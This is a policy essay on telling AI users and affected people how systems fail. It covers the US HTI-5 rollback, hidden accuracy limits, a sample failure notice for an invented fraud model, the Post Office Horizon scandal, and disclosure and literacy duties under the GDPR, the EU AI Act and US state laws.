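The United States has tried a more detailed list in hospitals. The federal health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in one of Medicare's programmes. Since January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 has required certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these cover, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer will monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

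ONC proposed removing the label in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. The rule removes all the source attributes and a requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). These changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

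According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for anti-discrimination rules. The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule. Some of the developers' complaints were about a different requirement, to support predictive tools built on any element of a standard data set. In the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), ONC reported their objection that this was costly and of "questionable value". ONC gave a phone number as an example of an element that such tools are unlikely to use.

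The proposed rule drew more than 6,400 public comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members would supposedly benefit from simpler software rules, asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. ONC did give way on other points. It dropped only 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, and kept the privacy and security criteria that the association had also defended.

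Critics say ONC considered the wrong readers. A clinician on a night shift has no time to read 31 attributes, but a hospital's procurement or safety committee can use them to choose a tool and later to check whether it performs as the developer promised. Showing that clinicians rarely opened the label would not refute this argument.

 

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises them to ask at purchase and again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the developer's standard terms. Developers may also have duties under FDA rules and anti-discrimination law, as the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out. ONC has left open whether it will return to AI oversight in its next rule, according to The Legal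 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### What one accuracy figure hides

Even a willing supplier can disclose something useless. The most common summary of a system's performance is the percentage of cases it gets right, which doesn't show when the system fails, how it behaves when it does, or whether it would give the same answer tomorrow.

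Suppose the benefits office's AI assistant reads 98 of 100 forms correctly on a single try. As a stricter test, the office runs every form ten times and counts only those the assistant reads correctly every time.

Suppose an assistant is tested ten times on each of 100 forms, and a form passes only if the assistant gets it right every time. If the assistant always fails on the same two forms, 98 pass. If it instead has a 2 per cent chance of failing on each form in each run, only about 82 are likely to pass. An overseer who checks the assistant once on a certain kind of form and finds it correct may therefore have learned less than she thinks.

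When a model does not know a fact, it can guess or decline to answer. A wrong guess and a refusal lower its accuracy score equally, but a wrong guess can mislead the caseworker, while a refusal only means she has to look up the rule herself.

Suppose two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions about benefit rules correctly. Of the remaining 20, the first guesses wrongly on 12 and declines to answer 8, while the second guesses wrongly on one and declines to answer 19. Both suppliers could truthfully advertise 80 per cent accuracy, but when the first assistant gives an answer, it is right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the second.

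An average can also hide which subjects or wordings cause errors. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the surface form of test questions reduced six models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, but by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. A benefits office would care much more about the figure for law than about the average.

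*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposes measuring models differently, by finding the hardest set of questions that a model answers without a mistake. A supplier using this method could report that its assistant copied every date correctly from typed forms but made mistakes on handwritten ones. The caseworker would then know which dates to check.

### A failure notice for the benefits office

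The following notice is for the invented fraud model. It is short enough for a caseworker to keep beside her screen, and each entry gives her something to look for or do.

| Entry | Text for the caseworker |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The model chooses claims for you to check. A flag is not evidence of fraud. The model does not read letters in the file. |
| Wrong flags | In this office, 7 in 10 flags are on honest claims. |
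| Known failure | Several claims from one address raise the score. When this causes the flag, 19 in 20 claims are honest. |
| How to recognise it | The screen shows "address" as the main reason, or the file mentions a hostel, refuge or shared house. |
| What to do | Look for a letter from the hostel or a tenancy agreement. If it is genuine and nothing else is wrong, dismiss the flag. You do not need a manager's approval. |
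| Missed fraud | The model misses 1 in 4 fraudulent claims. Check an unflagged claim as you would if there were no model. |
| Not tested | The supplier has no results for claimants who have moved three or more times in a year. |
| Version | This notice covers version 4 only. If your screen shows another version, ask your manager for a new notice. |
| Reporting | If you dismiss three similar flags in a week, send the file numbers to the model's manager, who will inform the supplier. |

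The supplier could not write all of this alone. It can report that the model catches 75 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 3.6 per cent of honest ones, but the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how much fraud there is. In this office, 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent. If another office received 10,000 claims, 5 per cent of them fraudulent, the same model would flag 375 fraudulent claims and about 340 honest ones, so just under half its flags would be wrong. A caseworker there who relied on this office's figure of 7 wrong flags in 10 would be too ready to dismiss flags. The supplier should therefore provide the two rates, and each office should calculate its own figure.

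The supplier may most want to leave out the entry on untested cases, but it takes little effort to write and keeps the caseworker from assuming that the system works on cases the notice doesn't mention. The notice leaves out how a fraud ring might corrupt the training data, which belongs in a separate document for managers because disclosing security weaknesses carries its own risks. A good notice does not guarantee better decisions. Some US courts require written warnings on the risk scores that judges see, but a judge can read the warning and still follow the score.

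Experienced staff also need to be told what has changed. Kahn and colleagues recommend that designers explain and justify any departure from an established design philosophy to people who used the earlier version. The 737 MAX pilots had learned on older 737s. Similarly, a caseworker who learned on version 3 of a system will keep her habits in version 4 unless someone tells her which ones no longer work.

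### Failures that nobody can list in advance

The fraud model does one job, so its supplier can test it thoroughly, but the office's AI assistant runs on a general-purpose model that also writes poems and computer code. Critics of disclosure say that nobody can list the failure modes of such a model, because its supplier does not know what people will ask it to do. A notice might even do harm if readers assumed that anything missing from it was safe.

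There is good evidence for the first part of the objection. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 per cent, which few people would have predicted from how well it did on reasoning and coding leaderboards. The models also tended to succeed on different problems, so an office that switches its assistant to another model cannot assume that the old notice still applies.

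Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that the versatility of language models can make them seem competent at everything, which hides their limits in particular fields. This is a reason for suppliers to tell users about the limits they have found. An incomplete list of failures is still useful if it is dated and shows what the supplier did not test.

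Supporters of disclosure usually reply to critics that it should continue after the sale. An office that discovers the assistant skips the second page of a certain form would tell the supplier, which would tell the other offices. This matters most for rare failures. If the assistant misreads one document in 5,000, an office that processes 10,000 a month will see the error about twice a month and may well attribute it to chance. Fifty such offices will together see it about a hundred times a month, and a supplier that collects their reports can spot the pattern.

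The AI Act requires only part of this. Suppliers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. They must also tell user organisations when they take corrective action because a system does not comply with the Act. A newly discovered weakness in a system that still complies might not trigger that duty, although a supplier that kept distributing instructions it knew to be incomplete would have difficulty complying with Article 13. The US aircraft law is clearer because it requires makers to report new information that would change what they told the regulator. The AI Act separately requires suppliers of general-purpose models to help firms that build on them understand the models' capabilities and limitations.

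User organisations can also test the assistant on their own work, which the supplier cannot do. The benefits office could take 300 closed files, have the assistant summarise each one, and compare the summaries with the originals. It should include difficult files, such as faint scans and letters that contradict each other, and run some files more than once to see whether the summaries change. It should rerun the whole set after each update.

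The office can calculate the limits of such a test. If the assistant makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen files, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below about 1 per cent. With 10,000 claims a month, the assistant could still make almost 100 errors a month. A small council may also struggle to spare anyone to read 300 files, so it would depend more on the supplier and on reports from larger offices.

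Records of everyday use can add to what the tests find. In a six-state Medicare pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them, according to government records that Nonalgorithmic describes. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. This does not prove that the AI was wrong each time, since it may have been designed to pass doubtful requests to a person, but a hospital or benefits office that kept the same record could see where to look first for errors. The public learned the Texas figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

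## The case for informing the people whom decisions affect

Advocates of informing affected people argue that these people often see an error first and have the strongest reason to report it. The claimant who lives in a hostel knows that something has gone wrong as soon as his payment stops. The supplier may never hear of him, and the caseworker has his file for a few minutes among hundreds of others. He also has more to lose than either of them, so he is likely to pursue the mistake after everyone else has moved on.

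But he may not understand what has happened. If the letter mentions only "concerns about your claim", he might think that a neighbour has reported him or that he filled in a form badly, and he will then answer the wrong accusation. People cannot contest a failure they do not know is possible, and they may not report it either, because each of them thinks it happened only to them.

The argument is stronger for systems whose decisions rest on facts that people can prove, such as where a benefits claimant lives. Someone refused a loan because a model predicts that she will default cannot show that she would have repaid it, and a job applicant rarely sees the candidates whom the software preferred. If they suspect an error, their best evidence is likely to be about how the system performs over many cases, and only the organisation or its supplier holds that evidence.

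### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's state-owned Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran, in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters manage most of the branches, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

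Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In October 2015, a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington in Ayrshire was taking £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. When she entered the delivery in Horizon, the screen did not clear, so she pressed Enter again, and the system recorded the delivery four times. The outreach branch then appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found 112 such events at 88 branches over five years. Computer Weekly made the bug public that year, and it later became evidence in court.

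Another fault, in 2010, affected about 60 branches. A branch's screen could show balanced accounts while the Post Office's central records showed a discrepancy. Notes of a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff list the risks of telling the branches, including a loss of confidence in Horizon and damage to court cases in which sub-postmasters were disputing its figures. In a document on the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website, the sub-postmasters' lawyers argued that for a significant period nobody had told their clients about this known defect.

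Fujitsu's support staff had a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them. It was much like the failure notice that the benefits caseworker needs, but it was for the support desk, not the sub-postmasters who had to cover the losses. Many sub-postmasters who rang the helpline remember staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that evidence to the public inquiry showed the Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster could not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

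Coyne (2019), the sub-postmasters' IT expert, examined Fujitsu's incident records for the court. He found that defects had gone undetected for long periods, and that the Post Office often learned of them only when sub-postmasters reported problems. The Post Office had also suspended investigations into bugs that it knew could cause discrepancies, because sub-postmasters were not reporting shortfalls. It was therefore relying on sub-postmasters to detect errors without telling them that Horizon made any. A sub-postmaster who believed he had miscounted would cover the shortfall from his savings and report nothing, and the Post Office then took the lack of a report as a sign that Horizon was working.

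A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to his judgment, lists the faults and the years they affected branches. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

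By then it was too late for most of the people the courts had convicted. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, or roughly seven times as many a year. This rise was perhaps the clearest sign that something was wrong, but no sub-postmaster could see it from their own branch alone.

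The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but it had to consider each case separately. After more than 100 successful appeals, Parliament took the unprecedented step of quashing most of the remaining convictions through an Act passed on 24 May 2024.

Sub-postmasters who used Capture, an earlier accounting program, have had no such Act. Forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that Capture was also reasonably likely to have caused shortfalls. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that the 29 people prosecuted must each go through the body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice, and that the peer James Arbuthnot pointed out they can hardly have kept their paperwork for 25 years. Telling people about a fault decades later helps them much less than telling them while they still have their records.

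### The presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters who went to trial could blame Horizon, but the law of evidence made that defence very hard to use. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors who relied on a computer's records to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. Since the repeal took effect, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

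The Post Office had argued for this change in its response to the Law Commission, according to Solicitors Journal, and it began prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in the year the change took effect. The barrister Paul Marshall, who represented some of the sub-postmasters, blames the reform on the mistaken beliefs that most computer errors are apparent to the person at the keyboard and that most are that person's fault.

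A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence needed to do so was inside a system that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could examine. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that they had no matching responsibility to reveal what might be unreliable. Sub-postmasters could do little more than point to the shortfall itself, which the prosecution was presenting as proof of theft.

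Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. In March 2026, peers tried to change the law through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. According to the record on Westminster Brief, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister showing that France, Germany and India demand more proof that computer evidence is reliable, and remarked that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could assert their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged". The peers withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to act through court rules.

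Those rules look modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof, in every case, that a computer had worked correctly. The worry is fair, since phone records and breath tests come from computers too. The committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers, but these concern compliance with existing conditions for admitting hearsay, so they would leave the presumption in place. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made in June, did not change the part on hearsay.

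### Four levels of disclosure

An organisation can tell an affected person four kinds of thing:

- **Level 1, use:** that a system is involved in the decision.
- **Level 2, reasons:** why it produced this result in this case.
- **Level 3, errors:** how often the system is wrong, and in what circumstances.
- **Level 4, challenge:** how to contest the decision, with what evidence and by when.

A higher-numbered level does not necessarily include the ones below it. A law can give people a right to challenge a decision without giving them information about errors. The sub-postmasters were in roughly this position. They used Horizon every day, could see the figure it had produced, and had a trial, but they lacked the Known Error Log.

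The GDPR gives people rights to know when automated decision-making is used, to learn the reasons for a decision and to challenge it, but mainly for the solely automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people in advance that such decision-making exists, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information later. Where Article 22 permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

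European regulators' guidelines on these articles give the example of a lender that tells applicants it regularly tests its scoring methods to keep them fair and effective. Applicants do not learn from this assurance how many errors the methods make.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what the "logic involved" means, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she might not pay. She asked the credit agency to explain. The court held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

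The agency had also cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. The court ruled that a company making this argument must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot make it a general rule to deny access when a trade secret is at stake. Someone independent will therefore at least see the material, a safeguard the sub-postmasters lacked for years.

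The judgment greatly improves people's access to the reasons for a decision. Under it, the benefits claimant might be told, "If three fewer people had claimed from your address, the model would not have flagged you." He would then know what triggered the flag, but not that flags with this trigger are wrong 19 times in 20, and he could easily conclude that he has broken a rule about sharing an address.

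He might not get even that under the GDPR, because a caseworker made the final decision. The EU AI Act fills part of this gap. Under Article 26(11), organisations that use listed high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article requires the decision to be fully automated, so the caseworker's involvement does not defeat the claim. But Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and neither article entitles the claimant to an error rate or a way to appeal.

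### Notices in three American laws

California's privacy rules require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for a significant decision about them. The notice covers the purpose, roughly how the technology works, and the person's rights. People can ask afterwards about the technology's logic and how the business used the output in their case. They can opt out unless an exception applies, such as the one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer. A 2023 draft would also have made businesses disclose whether anyone had evaluated the technology for validity, reliability and fairness, and what the outcome was. The final rules do not require businesses to disclose this information about errors.

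Colorado has moved in a similar direction. Its 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to prepare impact assessments that included a system's performance measures and known limitations, though only for their own files and the attorney general, not for consumers. In May 2026 the state replaced that Act before its main duties took effect, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the impact assessments. The new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026).

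Colorado's new AI statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosures by the same date (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, 2026), so consumers' notices could still become more detailed.

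New York City comes closest to requiring information about errors. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used, which qualifications and characteristics it will assess, and how to request a different selection process. The employer need not agree to such a request.

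The published audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.75. This shows an applicant that the tool may disadvantage women, but not how often it rejects people who could do the job. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would probably score close to 1 for every group, even though it would often choose the wrong people.

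| Rule | Use | Reasons | Errors | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Yes, mainly for solely automated decisions | Yes | No | Yes, with some exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | Yes, on request | No | No |
| California's privacy rules | Yes, in advance | Yes, on request | No | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
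| Colorado's 2026 law | Yes | Depends partly on rules due by January 2027 | No general duty to give error rates | Human review |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, in advance | Only what the tool assesses | Partly, as selection rates by group | May ask for another process |

None of the six rules fully reaches the level of errors, and only New York City's law partly does. Six rules are a small sample, and sector-specific laws may go further. Still, the gap is odd, because other provisions require someone to produce much of this information. The benefits office will already have the figures that its supplier must provide under Article 13 of the AI Act, but Article 26(11) does not require the office to give them to the claimant.

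### What the benefits claimant would read

Suppose caseworkers in the invented benefits office uphold 200 of the month's 500 flags and stop the payments, but 70 of those 200 claimants are honest. The office could estimate the number of honest claimants by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of stopped claims. The claimant in the hostel might then receive a letter with the following parts.

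| Level | Text for the claimant |
|---|---|
| 1. Use | A computer model chose your claim for checking. A caseworker then decided to stop your payment. |
| 2. Reasons | The model chose your claim mainly because several other people claim from your address. The caseworker was not satisfied that you live there. |
| 3. Errors | The model often picks honest claims, especially from people in hostels, refuges and shared houses. When a shared address is the main reason, 19 in 20 of the claims it picks are honest. Our caseworkers clear many of these people but not all. About 1 in 3 of the payments we stop belong to someone honest. |
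| 4. Challenge | If you live in a hostel, send us a signed letter from the manager by 14 March. A different caseworker will read it within five working days. You can ask us to keep paying you until then. The advice centre on this letter can help you free of charge. |

With only the first part, he knows whom to be angry with. The second part lets him guess that his address is the issue. The third part changes his understanding of his situation the most, because he learns that the office makes this mistake regularly and that he may have done nothing wrong. The third part also contains the detail about shared addresses, which a fraud ring would most like to read, although the ring would gain very little from "1 in 3".

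He will probably act on the fourth part, and if the office could send only one part, it should send that one. This weakens the case for including error information in individual letters, because he can get his money back by sending the hostel letter to the right address before the deadline, without knowing any statistics. But the fourth part is this specific only because the office knows about the failure mode. An office that didn't know would have written "send any relevant evidence", and he might have sent his bank statements instead.

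The choice of figure also matters. The model is wrong in 7 of 10 flags, but a caseworker removes many of the mistakes before letters go out, so that figure would exaggerate the chance that a claimant who gets a letter was flagged by mistake. The success rate of appeals can also mislead. If 35 of the 70 honest claimants appeal and win, and 5 of the 130 others appeal and lose, the office can truthfully report that seven in eight appeals succeed. This might encourage people to appeal, but someone could take it to mean that seven in eight stopped payments are mistakes. It also leaves out the 35 honest claimants who never appealed.

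### Who can use an error rate

Critics object that lay people cannot do much with such numbers. Honest and dishonest recipients get the same "1 in 3", so it cannot be used to tell them apart. A tribunal will decide a case on facts such as where the recipient lives, not on an average. The recipient may also be ill, short of money or unable to read the language well, and each extra sentence he has to read makes him more likely to miss the deadline. An office that wanted to discourage appeals could legally do so by adding statistics.

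Most of this is true of a claimant acting alone, but supporters reply that lawyers, unions and journalists can use the figures on his behalf. A welfare adviser who has seen forty letters about shared addresses could take the 19-in-20 figure to the office's managers, or to a court, and ask why the office still uses that trigger. No single claimant has the time or the evidence to challenge the system in this way.

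The Horizon case supports the reply. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in May 2009, and that September sub-postmasters formed an action group. People who had each thought they were the only one could now compare their experiences. Ten years later, lawyers and an IT expert used Fujitsu's technical records to win the sub-postmasters' case in court. The records were decisive, but hardly any sub-postmaster could have read them unaided.

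The case also shows that such help can be unreliable. The National Federation of SubPostmasters was supposed to represent them, but it publicly defended Horizon for years and came to depend on the Post Office for money. The lawsuit needed 555 claimants and outside funding. People in a hostel have no federation, and a local newspaper may not have a reporter to spare.

Advisers and journalists also need the information in a different form. They can't do much with one sentence in a private letter they may never see, and they should not have to collect hundreds of letters to find a pattern. The office would help them more by publishing its error rates every year, by type of claim and version of the model, along with the number of payments it stopped and later restored. The claimant's letter could then stay short, with one plain sentence saying that the model is often wrong about people in hostels,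 and directions for proving that he lives in one.

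## The case for a weak duty or none

A law that requires training courses, failure notices and letters to claimants takes up staff time at every organisation it covers, even those whose systems can do little harm. Critics of such laws rarely deny that understanding is useful, but they argue that organisations will pay for useful training without a law, and that a legal duty mainly adds the cost of proving that the training took place.

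Suppose a bakery has twelve employees, one of whom uses a chatbot to write captions for photographs of cakes. If the bakery must ensure that she understands AI sufficiently, the owner has no way of knowing how much is enough and will probably buy an online course and file the certificate. A careless competitor will ignore the law and assume that inspectors never visit bakeries. The duty costs the conscientious owner money without changing what the competitor does, and it puts cake captions under the same article as benefit claims.

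Critics won much of this argument in the EU in July 2026, when lawmakers weakened Article 4 of the AI Act.

### The original duty

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the *EU AI Act* required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and anyone else who operated AI systems for them. Employers had to consider what these people already knew, where they would use the system, and whom it would affect. A bakery could therefore do much less than a benefits office, and an employer that had honestly done its best had a defence. But the article did not say what level was sufficient, and it applied even to low-risk systems.

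The European Commission did not propose this duty. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added it while negotiating the Act, so the original impact assessment did not cover it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). At a round table in September 2025, participants complained that the authorities had wide discretion to decide what was sufficient.

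That month the Commission also surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had promised to meet some of the Act's requirements early, and received 44 responses. Of the respondents, 54 per cent said that uncertainty about Article 4, the literacy provision, had cost them extra money, although they were already taking steps to teach their staff. This lends some support to the objection about paper compliance, because working out what a law means does not teach anyone how a system fails. But the survey does not show what they spent the money on, and some of it may have paid for better courses.

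### The proposal to replace the duty with encouragement

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove the employer's duty. Under its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission and the member states would instead encourage providers and deployers to ensure sufficient literacy. The proposal calls the existing duty an "unspecified obligation". According to its preamble, the general duty was ineffective because no single solution suits every organisation, and it was an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies.

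The claim that the duty is ineffective is the most serious of these and has the least support. The duty had applied for less than eight months when the Pact survey closed, and the Commission had designed the survey to measure compliance costs, not what staff had learned. The remark about a single solution is also odd, since the original article required employers to adapt their measures to their own staff and systems.

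When the Commission invited comments on its plans that autumn, small companies wanted support tools, guidance and simpler compliance more than changes to the law, according to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing for Parliament's research service. They do not seem to have been asking for repeal.

### How the Commission reached €222.75 million

The Commission estimated that replacing the duty would save companies up to €222.75 million a year, more than half of the savings it expected from all its amendments to the Act.

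The EU has about 1.65 million enterprises with ten or more employees, and 13.5 per cent of them, or 222,750, use AI. The Commission assumed that Article 4 cost each enterprise using AI €1,000 a year beyond what it would have spent on training anyway.

The enterprise figures are statistics, but the Commission's average annual cost of €1,000 is close to a guess. In the Pact survey, 36 per cent of respondents put their extra annual cost at up to €10,000, 17 per cent at between €10,000 and €50,000, and 8 per cent at more than €100,000. The Commission assumed a much lower average because large companies, which have more people to train, were over-represented. Nearly half the respondents had more than 750 employees. It was reasonable to adjust for this, but the survey gives no basis for choosing €1,000 over €250 or €3,000. The saving would be about €56 million at €250 and €668 million at €3,000.

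The same reasoning complicates the claim that the duty burdens small firms most. If training costs more in large companies, small ones pay less in total, but they may still pay more per employee because every firm has to read the law and choose a training course. Suppose this costs each firm €600, and each employee's time costs another €20. The bakery, with 12 employees, would pay €840, or €70 per employee, while a company with 1,000 employees would pay €20,600, or about €21 per employee. The Commission's estimate cannot confirm this pattern because it uses one average for all companies and leaves out those with fewer than ten employees.

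It also puts no value on what the training achieves. At €1,000 per company, the duty would pay for itself if it prevented one €20,000 mistake a year for every twenty companies, but nobody knows whether it did. Neither the duty nor the plan to remove it had an impact assessment. The Commission did not assess the plan because, it said, the amendments were technical and left no alternatives worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates for the Commission's wider digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided".

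### What governments and Parliament wanted

In February 2026, governments sent the Council written comments on a draft compromise that kept the Commission's idea of encouragement. Germany wrote that the duty had caused too much uncertainty among businesses. It wanted the preamble to mention company management's general duties in selecting and deploying employees, and asked for free online courses. Spain had no objection to the draft.

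Estonia opposed moving responsibility away from employers, and suggested that governments support them instead, especially small ones. Slovenia wanted to keep a duty for all AI systems, because staff should know the basics of how a system works, its limits and how it may affect people's rights. It warned that public support should not replace "clear and binding obligations".

Slovenia also called for "stronger and more precise requirements", and indeed the argument from vagueness supports a clearer duty at least as well as a weaker one. The authorities could tell the bakery that ten minutes on checking captions is enough. Critics can fairly answer that nobody could write such rules for every use of AI, or keep them up to date.

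Encouraging literacy instead of requiring it also costs money. Poland wanted the Commission to provide training materials and funding, particularly for small companies and public bodies. Sweden wanted governments to rely on existing resources, and it wanted the text to specify budget neutrality. If Sweden's view had prevailed, the employer's duty would have disappeared with no new money to replace it. Portugal worried that standards of literacy would diverge between countries.

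Outside the governments, the two European data protection bodies that gave a formal opinion opposed the change to Article 4. Niestadt also lists the consumer organisation BEUC and the Standing Committee of European Doctors as opponents and two telecoms associations as supporters. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March.

The European Parliament's culture and education committee wanted to keep the original duty by deleting the Commission's change. Its *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2026) links literacy to people's ability to recognise algorithmic bias, discrimination and disinformation, and so to democratic oversight of AI. It describes public education as a complement to employers' efforts to educate their own staff. The benefits office illustrates why one cannot replace the other. A school or a public campaign can teach people that models make mistakes,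 but only the office can teach its caseworker about shared addresses.

Later in March, the full Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a middle course that kept the duty but dropped the "sufficient level" of literacy. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, companies would have to take steps to help improve their staff's literacy, and public authorities would support them, for example through public-private partnerships.

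Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The new Article 4 has been in force since 27 July. Cuatrecasas points out that it follows Parliament's formula almost word for word.

The lawmakers also changed the reasoning in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They kept the point about the burden on smaller companies but dropped the claim that a general duty is ineffective. They wrote only that "stringent obligations" to ensure a sufficient level of understanding would not suit every organisation.

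### What an employer can be faulted for

| Version | Who must act | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers | "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" |
| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | "encourage providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures" |
| In force since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with public support | "take measures to support the development of AI literacy"; no duty to "guarantee any specific level" for any individual |

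Suppose the benefits office gives its caseworker a good course, and she still believes a flag proves fraud. Under the original article, an authority could have treated her mistake as a sign that her literacy was insufficient, and the office would have had to show that it had done its best. Under the new article, her mistake alone is not a breach.

An authority can still fault an office that does nothing. It could probably also fault one that shows every employee the same video about chatbots when its caseworkers use a fraud model, because the measures must still take account of the context and the people affected.

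Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *AI literacy* that employers need not use a standardised course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer, but should consider the risks of the specific system and keep up with changes. It also warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. An employer may therefore still be held responsible for what its staff did not know, although Article 4 no longer sets a level of literacy.

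The new wording is weaker but hardly clearer, since "support the development" could mean a lunchtime talk or a year of evening classes. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states, must recommend common objectives. Until they do, the bakery's owner will know little more than before about what the law requires.

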